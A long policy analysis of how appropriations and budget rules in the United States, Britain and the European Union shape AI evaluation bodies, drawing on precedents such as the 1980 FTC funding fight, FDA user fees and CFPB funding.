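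The September stopgap shows that appropriators can act quickly when they want to. OMB had proposed a rule that would give political appointees a bigger role in reviewing research grants. Congress used the stopgap to block that rule, or anything substantially like it, until 11 December. When the White House then considered an executive order to impose similar reviews at the National Institutes of Health, Collins wrote to OMB and the institutes' director on 22 September, and by the next day the White House was reportedly backing away from the order. Universities in every state depend on those grants, while the centre has no comparable group of supporters.

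The next stopgap would be an obvious place for a sentence about the evaluation centre's reports, but the negotiators are busy with Iran. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House committee, has told reporters he won't accept any funding restrictions that President Trump opposes. The prospects improve after 3 January, when Democrats take over both committees. *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills to Rein* (2026), from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, urges Congress to use the 2027 bills to restrain the executive. Any such provision would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the evaluation centre would compete for attention with programmes a thousand times its size.

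## How to tell whether a funding lever changed an agency's work

To avoid a budget cut or a rider, an agency may drop work that its appropriators dislike before they act. Political scientists call this anticipatory compliance. It makes the effects of budget control hard to measure, because an outsider who sees no cut or rider cannot tell whether the appropriators have full control of the agency or none.

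In 2002, a senator stopped two agencies from carrying out a plan by threatening to cut their budgets, without actually cutting them. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which both enforce competition law, had agreed on a new way to divide industries between them. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired both the Commerce Committee and the appropriations subcommittee that funded the two agencies, threatened to reduce both budgets if the plan went ahead (Kovacic and Winerman, *The Federal Trade Commission as an Independent Agency*, 2015). The Justice Department withdrew, and the plan failed. Outsiders know that the threat was the reason only because Hollings made it in public.

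### The commission that closed for a day

The best-known academic dispute about this problem also concerns the FTC. In the 1970s the commission sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. By 1979 critics were calling it a runaway agency, and senators attacked it at hearings that September. Industry groups concentrated on the bill to renew its authorisation, which Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, called the commission's "Achilles' heel".

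Congress had still not finished that bill in April 1980, when the FTC's money was about to run out. Until then, agencies whose funding lapsed had kept working while they waited for Congress to act. On 25 April, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti advised that this was illegal. The House Appropriations Committee was considering $55 million for the FTC, but some representatives wanted to withhold it until President Carter signed limits on the commission's powers, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025). Bangor Daily News' *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019) reports that lobbyists for the broadcasting and sugar industries had encouraged them. Almost all of the FTC's 1,600 employees had to stop work for a day, until Congress passed the limits and then emergency funding.

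Carter signed the limits on 28 May. U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (1980) is an authorising law, but several of its sections work like riders:

| Subject | What the act did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Children's advertising | Barred the pending rule if the FTC based it on unfairness | Permanent |
| Other advertising | Barred spending on new rules based on unfairness | Fiscal 1980–82 |
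| Funeral homes | Barred spending on a rule that went beyond price lists and a few abuses | Fiscal 1980–82 |
| Farm cooperatives | Barred spending on cases about conduct exempt from competition law | Fiscal 1980–82 |
| Insurance | Barred studies unless a majority of either chamber's commerce committee asked for one | Permanent |
| All new trade rules | Let the two chambers together reject a rule within 90 days of session | Until September 1982 |

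Congress later extended the power to reject rules by a year, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The act also raised the FTC's authorised spending from $70 million in fiscal 1980 to $80 million in 1982. The increase was probably less than inflation, but someone who looked only at the dollar amounts would have thought Congress was expanding the commission.

### Following the subcommittee

*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) argued that the FTC had been following Congress all along, although most people saw the events of 1980 as Congress finally acting against an agency that had ignored it. Scholars had cited rare hearings and quick budget approvals as evidence that agencies were independent. Weingast and Moran replied that Congress would behave the same way if its control were so effective that it seldom had to intervene. They had explained the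 study to general readers in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982).

To tell the two possibilities apart, they checked whether the FTC's choice of cases changed with the views of the senators who oversaw it. They measured those views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. The ratings alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC issues.

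Weingast and Moran compared the liberalism ratings of the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee with the mix of FTC cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a new law on consumer credit, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protected small businesses.

After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's fourteen members stayed on it, and the Senate reduced it to six seats. Members' average service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating dropped from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran concluded that the old subcommittee had wanted the FTC's investigations and rules, and that the new one punished the commission before it could change direction. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk,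 was unlikely to change direction quickly because he had written much of the consumer legislation as a Senate aide.

This was a clever way to look for control that leaves no visible trace, but it explains the years before 1977 better than the retreat. The estimates end in 1976, so they predict what the FTC would do under a more conservative subcommittee but don't measure what it did. The fall in ratings also came after most of the new members had arrived. Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, became chairman in 1977, and the chairman's rating then fell from 50 to 32. Some senators were evidently changing their votes, perhaps because the public was turning against regulation. That shift could have affected the FTC directly.

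The study is even weaker evidence about the effect of funding. The consumer affairs subcommittee held hearings and wrote laws but did not write the FTC's appropriation. Weingast and Moran thought budgets were one of several channels of influence, along with appointments and informal monitoring by congressional staff, and their figures cannot separate the effects of these channels. The members who withheld the FTC's money in April 1980 were in the House, and the study did not measure the House's views.

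### Moe's reply

In 1987 the political scientist Terry Moe argued that Weingast and Moran had misread both the commission and the committees. In his account, as summarized in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the article, politicians had for years used the FTC mainly to give jobs to their supporters. After a damaging report by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed many of these people and made the FTC an active consumer agency. Many members of Congress resisted because they were losing jobs to hand out. In Moe's view, Weingast and Moran credited Congress with a change that the President had led.

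The two histories overlap more than either side acknowledged. Kovacic and Winerman note that Nader's report and an American Bar Association report also led Congress to demand basic changes at the FTC.

Moe also doubted that committees could punish an agency as easily as the theory assumed. Other committees and the full chamber must agree to a budget cut, and the President chooses the agency's leaders. A cut is also a poor punishment for an agency that does too little, because it will then do even less. For example, if appropriators thought the American centre was testing too few models, cutting its testing staff would be unlikely to help. Moe's objection is weaker when members want an agency to do less, as they did in 1980.

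Other critics had already challenged the statistics, and Weingast and Moran replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). Weingast also applied the theory to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, in *The congressional-bureaucratic system*. There he called his claim that Congress was supreme "an extreme view" and left open a milder one, in which Congress shares influence with others. The milder view fits the FTC better, because the agency plainly did not ignore Congress, but nobody has shown that Congress alone decided what it did.

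### Signals, riders and reports

Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, asked whether a budget change affects an agency by changing what it can afford or by signalling what politicians want. He modelled an agency whose officials learn from successive budgets. He found that the budget works as a signal rather than mainly through the total amount of money, and that layers of management delay the agency's response.

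A small cut can change an agency's work more than its size suggests. If the American centre lost $500,000 and its managers took the cut as a warning about biological testing, they might end that work altogether. The effect can also be delayed because the centre sits under both NIST and the Commerce Department, so comparing only the year before a cut with the year after could miss it.

MacDonald (2010), in *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, argued that riders let congressional majorities get policies closer to what they want than they otherwise could. He tested this by analysing the number of riders in appropriations bills. His later study, *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, examined riders that blocked regulations between 1989 and 2009. It supported the view that riders help Congress most under divided government, when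 Congress otherwise has little influence over agencies. The United States will have divided government again from January 2027, so riders on AI testing may become more likely.

A count of riders measures how often Congress used the lever, but not how much agencies changed. Each rider adds one to the count, whether it forbids something the agency never planned to do or leads frightened managers to give up far more than the text requires.

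Congress can also instruct agencies through committee reports. Bolton (2022), in *Gridlock, Bureaucratic Control, and Nonstatutory Policymaking in Congress*, collected reports by the House and Senate appropriations committees from fiscal 1923 through 2019 and argued that Congress uses such reports to constrain the executive when gridlock makes laws hard to pass. In a year with few riders, the committees may therefore have put their demands in reports instead, and a researcher who counted only riders could wrongly conclude that Congress had left agencies alone.

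### Four questions to ask

These studies describe general tendencies. To judge a single case, a reader can ask four questions.

Anyone checking whether a funding lever changed an agency's work should count each kind of output separately, because a total can hide a decline in one kind. In fiscal 1980 the FTC still issued 13 complaints about competition and 21 final consent orders from consumer investigations, according to its *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* (1980). But it retreated from rule-writing. It refused a petition for a rule on corrective advertising and proposed to drop two phases of its planned rule on food advertising. The health research agency AHCPR likewise kept most of its budget after 1995 but gave up its guidelines.

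*Did the lever come first?* Agencies may change their work before a law is signed, so researchers should look for changes from the first credible threat, such as a hearing or a letter from a chair. The FTC made its decision on food advertising between October 1979 and September 1980, after the Senate hearings but possibly before the act. But members of Congress complain about agencies constantly, so almost any change will follow some complaint. It is safer to choose the starting date before looking at the agency's output.

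*What else could explain the change?* The FTC described its food advertising decision as a way to reduce burdens on business, and its economists were by then weighing the costs and benefits of proposed rules. Regulation (1980), a policy magazine, reported that the commission was also losing in court and facing hostile editorials. In a lecture after losing the chairmanship, Pertschuk (1981) blamed the 1980 act on political organising by business. Lobbyists who wanted the FTC to retreat could have pressed the commission and Congress at the same time.

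Comparing two kinds of work within one agency can rule out some of these explanations. Suppose the American centre tests ten models for biological risks and ten for cyberattacks in one year. A committee then complains about the biological tests, and the centre's budget falls by 20 percent. If the centre tests four models for biological risks and eight for cyberattacks the next year, the smaller budget probably explains two of the six lost biological tests. The complaint could explain the other four, but so could a few biologists resigning.

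If an agency resumed the work when a funding restriction ended, the restriction was probably why it had stopped. If the agency did not resume it, the cause is less clear, because people leave and priorities change. Most of the spending bans in the 1980 act covered only three fiscal years. But in 1981 President Reagan made James Miller, who favoured less regulation, chairman of the FTC, and the commission ended its children's advertising proceeding that year. The FTC under Miller had little wish to revive the old programme, regardless of what Congress allowed.

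A rule on used cars is slightly better evidence. In 1982 Congress used its new power to reject an FTC rule that would have made dealers disclose defects they knew about. The Supreme Court struck down that power in 1983, for constitutional reasons unrelated to used cars. The FTC issued a new rule in 1984 but left out the disclosure requirement for known defects, so it resumed only part of the work. Miller was still chairman, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to Congress. Gun research is a clearer case, because it grew again after Congress provided money in 2020 without changing the Dickey Amendment's wording.

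Judged by these four questions, the 1980 act clearly narrowed what the FTC could do about funerals and insurance, since the act's text names both. It is much less certain that Congress caused the commission's wider retreat in the 1980s, because a new president and a new chairman wanted that retreat too.

### Records to collect on an AI evaluator

For the American centre, an outsider would need several kinds of record:

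| Record | Where to find it | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports published | The centre's website and archived copies | Longer delays, or a subject missing | The findings are classified |
| Models tested | Developers' own safety documents, which often name outside testers | Fewer models from one country | A developer refused access |
| Staff in each team | Budget requests and NIST's slides for its advisory committee | One team shrinks much faster than the others | Companies hired the specialists |
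| Subjects covered | Each year's description of the tests | A danger drops off the list | Another agency took over the work |
| Money | Spending plans and apportionments | Less money for one kind of test | Computing became cheaper |
| Pressure from Congress | Hearings, letters, bills and committee reports | A complaint shortly before a change | The complaint concerned something else |

Published reports are the easiest of these to count, but they can mislead. The centre's reports stopped in June 2026, though its appropriation hadn't changed and testing reportedly continued. Someone who counted only reports might conclude that appropriators had shut the testing down.

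The numbers will also be small. If the centre normally completes six thorough evaluations a year and the total varies randomly (following a Poisson distribution), it will complete three or fewer about one year in seven by chance, so a fall from six to three is weak evidence of pressure. A fall to one or none would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

Plans are the best record of anticipatory compliance, because they show what managers intended before anyone objected. If the centre published a list at the start of the year of the subjects it meant to test, outsiders could see what it dropped. Without a published list, they can request drafts and emails under the Freedom of Information Act or interview former staff. But agencies may withhold internal deliberations, and people who left in anger may overstate the pressure.

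The change of committee chairs in January 2027 will offer a cleaner test than the FTC case did. Carter became president just as the new Senate subcommittee took over in 1977, whereas President Trump will still be in office when control of Congress changes in 2027. Using this test requires a record, made now, of which models the centre examines and for which dangers. If the mix then shifts towards what the new chairs ask for, while the White House's instructions and developers' cooperation stay the same, the chairs will be the most likely cause.

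## How Britain and the European Union fund their AI evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget about eight times the American centre's appropriation, but the House of Commons does not vote on it separately. In the European Union, the European Parliament and the member states can raise, cut or freeze individual budget lines, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, does not have its own line.

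### The British institute's budget

The British government set up the institute in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute has no statutory powers, and developers give it access voluntarily, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* notes.

The institute's funding starts with a spending review, in which the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and investment budgets until 2029–30. Research counts as investment, so the institute has planned funding until March 2030, whereas the American centre depends on Congress for funding every year.

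The review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) divided this into £60 million a year for four years, less than the £66 million planned for 2025–26. The department said this was enough to maintain current operations. If inflation averaged 2 percent, £60 million in the last year would buy what £56.5 million buys in the first. DSIT (2026) confirmed the £60 million for 2026–27 and called it a cut of £9 million, or 13 percent, so the institute's final budget for 2025–26 must have been about £69 million.

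Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, has since reversed the cut. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in the October Budget but did not say over how many years. The money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year if it were spread over the three years from April 2027. If it were all spent in one year, the budget would triple to £180 million.

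Press comparisons with the American centre vary because journalists used different years and included different American funds. Transformer and ABC News gave ratios without the British sums, but the likely sums can easily be worked out. In October, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News converted £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound.

| Comparison | Likely British budget | American money | Ratio |
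|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer: "almost six times" | £66 million, 2025–26 ($89 million) | $15 million, including half of the centre's loan | 5.9 |
| ABC News: the centre has "about one-eighth" | £60 million, 2026–27 ($81 million) | $10 million appropriation | 8.1 |
| Latest British year, all American money | £60 million, 2026–27 ($81 million) | $15 million | 5.4 |

Mint's *AI oversight* compared the older British figure with the smaller American one, which gives a ratio of almost nine. The ratio of eight is right for comparing what the two governments provide each year, but 5.4 is better for comparing what the two evaluators could spend in 2026.

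DSIT's budget tables don't include staff numbers for the institute. The institute mentioned more than 100 technical staff in its 2025 recruitment notices, and Transformer wrote in 2026 that the institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. The ratio between their budgets is even larger, so the institute probably spends more per person on computing and outside research.

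### What the Commons votes on

Each spring, every department asks the Commons for its year's money in a main estimate. It can ask for changes the following winter in a supplementary estimate. For 2026–27, DSIT asked for four spending totals and a limit on cash. The institute's £60 million made up 0.4 percent of the investment total of £15,209 million.

The estimate divides these totals into broad headings, one of which covers AI along with broadband and the broadcasting regulator. The institute appears by name only in a table of research spending, which DSIT added to its explanatory memorandum at the Commons science committee's request. DSIT warned that the table was not "a firm spending commitment".

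MPs cannot raise an estimate, because under a centuries-old rule only the Crown, in practice ministers, may ask Parliament for money. They may reduce or reject one, but they may not attach conditions or move the money to another purpose, so they have no equivalent of an American rider. Even a reduction is very unlikely, because a government that lost a Commons vote on its spending would probably fall. The Commons last cut an estimate in 1919, when it refused to pay for a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

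An MP who wanted to stop a £500,000 evaluation would have to persuade the Commons to cut that sum from a £15.2 billion total, and ministers could then make the saving elsewhere.

The nearest thing to a rider is the ambit, a legally binding description of what each estimate's money may pay for, but ministers write it. DSIT revised its ambit for 2026–27 to make sure it covered everything the department did.

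Ministers may also announce spending long before MPs vote on it. In the summer of 2025 they announced an investment in the satellite company Eutelsat, and DSIT later asked Parliament to approve £141 million for it in a supplementary estimate.

### Ministers and the Treasury

Ministers can redirect the institute's money much more easily than MPs can. DSIT described its research figures as a guide and said it would move money away from work that was not delivering the expected results. The Treasury protects a few of the department's budgets, including £49.8 million for Sovereign AI, which invests in British AI companies, but it does not protect the institute's. Ministers could therefore have moved £10 million from the institute to quantum research during the year without asking Parliament. They would normally have needed the Treasury's agreement to spend that money on running costs, because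 the Treasury keeps investment money separate.

A Prime Minister can quickly move an evaluator to another department. On 22 July 2026, Burnham's government announced that it was breaking up DSIT and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Commons did not have to approve the move first. When a government makes such a move, the money usually follows in a later estimate. For example, the Cabinet Office's estimate for 2026–27 included £580 million for a security fund that had moved from the Foreign Office, according to Beyond the Vote's *Main Estimates Memoranda 2026-27* (2026).

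The move may make the institute's budget harder to follow. The Cabinet Office sends its estimates to a different select committee, on public administration, which may need to ask for the institute's figure again. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. Losing a few senior testers could easily do more harm than a small budget cut.

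That summer, Burnham and his Chancellor, John Healey, told the Cabinet to pay for new priorities out of existing budgets by cutting "unproductive or legacy programmes", as LBC's *Healey tells ministers to prepare to make cuts* reported. The institute could have faced cuts, but three months later it received the £120 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* notes that the industry had asked for more money for the institute, but the government made the decision.

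The four-year plan could still change. LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts* reports that departments must cut their investment budgets by 1 percent from 2027–28 to 2029–30 to help pay for defence, and that Healey has signalled harder choices in a new spending review in 2027. If the 1 percent cut were spread evenly, the institute would lose only £0.6 million a year from its original £60 million, but the new review could change its budget far more.

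### Committees without the purse

British select committees can question ministers, publish evidence and make recommendations, but they can't withhold money if the government ignores them. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* asked the next government to name any developer that had refused the institute access to its models before release. An American subcommittee could have put a similar request in a report and cut the department's money if the department didn't act.

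In November 2026 the business and science committee called for a new regulator, separate from the institute, with power to delay or prohibit the release of a model, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would supply technical evidence. The separation might help the institute's testers, since companies would have less reason to lobby against its budget if another body made the decisions. But the committee can't create the regulator itself and has to persuade ministers to bring in a bill.

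Committees are better at making information public. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the institute had written to him that weekend. He read out its warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. MPs learned the institute's view within days, though Burnham chose which passages to read.

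The institute's weakest point may be its access to models rather than its funding. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The following month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. As long as access remains voluntary, a foreign government may be able to stop a British evaluation that Parliament and the Treasury both want.

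### Posts and programme money in Brussels

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers to require information and access to models, whereas the British institute has to negotiate access. Those powers took effect in August 2026. The office is part of the European Commission's digital department, and its funding comes from the Commission's general staff budget and Digital Europe, a programme that also pays for supercomputers and digital skills.

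The AI Office has two main kinds of staff: those who fill posts (permanent officials and temporary agents) and contract agents, who do not need a post. Each year, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, set the number of posts for the whole Commission, and the Commission decides how many go to the Office. The Commission can pay some contract agents from programme money.

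The Commission relied on programme money from the start. It planned to hire about 100 people for the AI Office and pay them by reallocating money within the Digital Europe budget, according to Kroet (2024), in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. Member states questioned the plan. Digital Europe runs only until the end of 2027, and the Commission has proposed folding it into a larger competitiveness fund, so the Office will soon have to compete for funding again.

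By mid-2026 the EU's AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. The figures came out because a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. If each person cost €150,000 a year, the whole staff would cost €21 million a year and the safety staff €6 million, before any spending on computing. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety.

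Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, thinks the Office is much too small. In an article republished by European Business Review, he argued that its regulation and safety units should together have over 200 people. Nair reported that the Office has since sought about 40 more contract agents, with applications due by 8 September 2026. If it filled every place and nobody left, the whole Office would have about 180 staff, fewer than Voss wanted for those two units.

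Voss's figure is hard to judge because an enforcement body needs lawyers and investigators as well as testers. But 40 safety staff is few for an office that has to check several large developers and defend its findings in court. The British institute, which has no laws to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff.

### Amendments, reserves and discharge

Every year the Commission proposes a budget, the Council takes a position on it, and the European Parliament votes on amendments. Unlike the Commons, it can propose increases as well as cuts, within ceilings the EU sets for seven years at a time. If Parliament and the Council disagree, their negotiators have 21 days to agree on a joint text.

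The Council of the EU's *2026 Budgetary Procedure* (2025), which covers institutions other than the Commission, lists the draft figure, each side's position in the negotiations and the agreed figure for every budget line. For example, negotiators reduced Parliament's own salary line from €100.9 million to about €99.0 million. Nobody could trace a change to the AI Office's funding this way, because its costs are part of much larger lines.

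Parliament and the Council can also place part of a budget line in reserve, which the Commission can't spend until they agree to release it. In 2021 Parliament voted to hold back €90 million of the next year's budget for Frontex, the EU's border agency, until it met conditions that included hiring more human rights monitors. Legislators could freeze some of Digital Europe's AI money until the AI Office published its testing methods, though this might also harm other projects funded from the same line.

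The last control is the discharge, Parliament's yearly decision on whether to approve how the Commission spent its budget. It comes too late to stop an evaluation, because Parliament will not vote on spending from 2026 until the spring of 2028. Refusing discharge takes no money away, but it can have serious political consequences. In December 1998, Parliament refused to approve the Commission's 1996 accounts, and the whole Commission resigned three months later amid allegations of fraud and favouritism.

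### Stopping one evaluation

Suppose a politician wants to stop the test of one particular model.

| System | Who could stop it through money | How fast | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST's managers | Days, for a small sum | Probably nothing |
| United States | The White House budget office | Days, when it next releases money | A condition in a published apportionment |
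| United States | An appropriations subcommittee chair | Days by telephone, months through a bill | Nothing from a call, but the text of a rider |
| Britain | Ministers or the Treasury | Days | Probably nothing |
| Britain | The House of Commons | Not in practice | A debate and a vote |
| European Union | The Commission's managers | Days | Probably nothing |
| European Union | Parliament and the Council | Months | A published amendment or reserve |

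In all three systems, the executive can stop a test quickly and quietly by reassigning its staff or computers. Among legislators, only the American subcommittee chair could plausibly stop a single evaluation within days and leave no public record, because NIST's managers know that the chair will write their next budget. A British committee chair could not threaten the institute's budget, and an MEP would need a majority in Parliament and usually the Council's agreement.

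The same chair could also write money into the act to save an evaluation that the executive wanted to drop. British MPs have no such power. If ministers quietly ended the institute's tests for biological weapons, a committee that found out could only complain. MEPs could add money for AI safety but could not make the Commission test a particular model. But they could ask why it was not enforcing a law that they had helped to write.

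## Protecting an evaluator's budget, and what that costs in accountability

A legislature can make an evaluator's funding harder to cut, redirect or delay. The table lists the main ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Closure by a Commerce Secretary | Cuts, riders, report language, late money |
| Separate account | Diversion by NIST's managers | Cuts, riders, late money |
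| Floor in the text of the law | Diversion, and quiet withholding by the White House | Next year's cut, riders |
| Money that does not expire | Loss at the end of the year | Cuts, riders, cancellation by law |
| Payments from other agencies | Dependence on one subcommittee | The paying agencies' wishes |
| Industry fees | Cuts, if the agency can spend the fees without an appropriation | Refusal to collect, pressure from payers |
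| Permanent funding | Annual cuts, stopgaps and lapses | New laws, a director who won't use the money |

### Protection within the annual bill

A founding statute provides no money. The Office of Technology Assessment still has one, and has had no staff since the 1990s.

If the centre had a separate account, the law would set its budget, and NIST's managers could not spend that money on other research. Recent acts have, however, let the Commerce Department transfer up to 5 percent of an account, or $500,000 of a $10 million account. A separate account would also restrict extra funding. When Congress funds a specific purpose, an agency generally may not add money from a more general account, so NIST could no longer give the centre an extra $3 million for computing from its laboratory budget.

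A floor of "not less than $10,000,000" within NIST's research account would probably suit a small centre better, because NIST could still give the centre more. If the White House withheld that sum, GAO could report it as an impoundment. Appropriators could lower the floor the next year.

NIST's research money already stays available until NIST spends it, so the centre could keep a reserve. To cover a funding lapse of 43 days, like the one in autumn 2025, a centre with an annual budget of $10 million would need about $1.2 million. But appropriators can see unspent balances and often treat them as a reason to provide less.

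Other agencies could also pay for tests, because the Economy Act of 1932 lets one agency buy services from another. If the Department of Homeland Security bought $5 million of tests a year from a centre with a $10 million appropriation, the CJS subcommittees would control only two-thirds of the centre's income. However, the department would choose those tests and might keep the results secret.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would generally require NIST to reimburse the Department of Energy for computing and expertise from the department's laboratories. That would make the centre's own appropriation matter more.

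### How drug companies pay the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on industry fees since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies had complained that the agency had too few staff to review new medicines promptly. They agreed to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to deadlines. It now aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new types of drug within ten months of accepting them for review. The fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs.

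Congress kept considerable control over this money. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only as the annual appropriations act allows. It must also refund a year's fees if its ordinary appropriation for salaries and expenses falls below the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. This condition stops Congress from using the fees to replace tax money. It also gives drug companies a reason to lobby for the FDA's ordinary budget, because without the fees the FDA would take longer to review their applications.

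Reviews became much faster. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 3.1 percent for approvals in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 percent in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

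The deadlines are more worrying. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, it is stronger evidence against tight deadlines than against fees, since a tax-funded agency could also rush to meet a deadline.

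It is harder to tell whether the fees make the FDA too friendly to industry. The agency negotiates the terms with companies before Congress renews the law every five years. The current law expires in September 2027. But companies cannot sell a drug without the FDA's approval, however much they pay, so the agency negotiates from a strong position. The American centre has no comparable power over developers.

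A deadline could also do more harm in AI than in drug review, where a drug stays off the market if the FDA misses its deadline. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. MeriTalk reports that a developer could release the model if the government did not finish in time. OpenAI's proposal for the American centre has a similar rule.

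### Nuclear fees and a hostile chair

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors, shows that fees alone do not protect an agency from appropriators. A 2019 law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, except for certain excluded work, from the companies it regulates. The NRC charges an hourly rate for reviewing applications and an annual fee for each reactor. But Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend.

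In 1998 Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He thought the commission was too hostile to the nuclear industry. In his book *A Brighter Tomorrow* (2004), Domenici described telling the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, that he would cut its budget by a third unless it changed its approach. The NRC then sped up changes that the industry wanted, some of which were already under way. The cut would have saved taxpayers very little, because licensees already paid for nearly all of the budget.

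Depending on few payers has also caused problems for the NRC. As reactors closed, the owners of the remaining ones complained about having to cover a larger share of the agency's costs. The 2019 law capped the annual fee per reactor. An AI fee would probably start with far fewer payers than the NRC has.

### Charging while testing is voluntary

The centre may already be able to charge for tests. A 1952 law lets agencies charge for a service that gives the recipient a special benefit, and NIST already charges for calibrating instruments. But a developer that disliked the price or expected a bad result could decline the test, so the centre's income would depend on pleasing the companies it tests. NIST would also have to send the money to the Treasury unless it had specific authority to keep it.

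A fee would provide reliable funding only if developers had to pay it whether or not they volunteered for testing. Congress would need to define who pays, limit the amount, and let the centre spend the proceeds. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a similar levy on pipeline companies to pay for a federal safety programme. It held that Congress could let an agency impose such a charge, even if the charge was really a tax, as long as Congress set adequate limits.

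The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains most of these elements. The centre's director could charge developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. Total charges could not exceed the centre's costs. The money would go into a separate Treasury fund, which the director could spend "without further appropriation".

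If eight companies shared a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $12.5 million. That would be a minor expense for a large developer but 2.5 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold. A charge in proportion to revenue would be fairer. The draft also defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing, some would stop owing the fee.

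Three further details weaken the plan. The draft allows the director to charge a fee but does not require it. Setting the fee requires a formal rule, which could take a year, and the section expires three years after enactment. The draft also has nothing like the FDA's condition on ordinary appropriations, so Congress could respond to the new income by cutting the centre's tax money to zero.

### The consumer bureau

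The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has much stronger protection from appropriators, because the appropriations committees have no vote on the amount it receives. Congress created it in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce consumer law against banks and other lenders. Each quarter its director asks the Federal Reserve, the central bank, for the money the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must provide it, up to a yearly cap. The cap was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, with later adjustments for rising costs.

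A group of payday lenders argued that this arrangement violated the Constitution because Congress had not appropriated the money. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. The Constitution does not require Congress to vote on the sum every year. So Congress could lawfully give an AI evaluator permanent funding.

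The bureau's opponents soon found other ways to restrict its money. President Trump dismissed its director in February 2025, which he could do because the Court had struck down the director's protection from removal in 2020. Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became acting director. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, ordered staff to stop most work, and tried to dismiss most of them. Employees' unions and other groups sued to stop him.

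In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which cut the most the bureau could request from about $823 million to about $446 million. It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget laws pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes.

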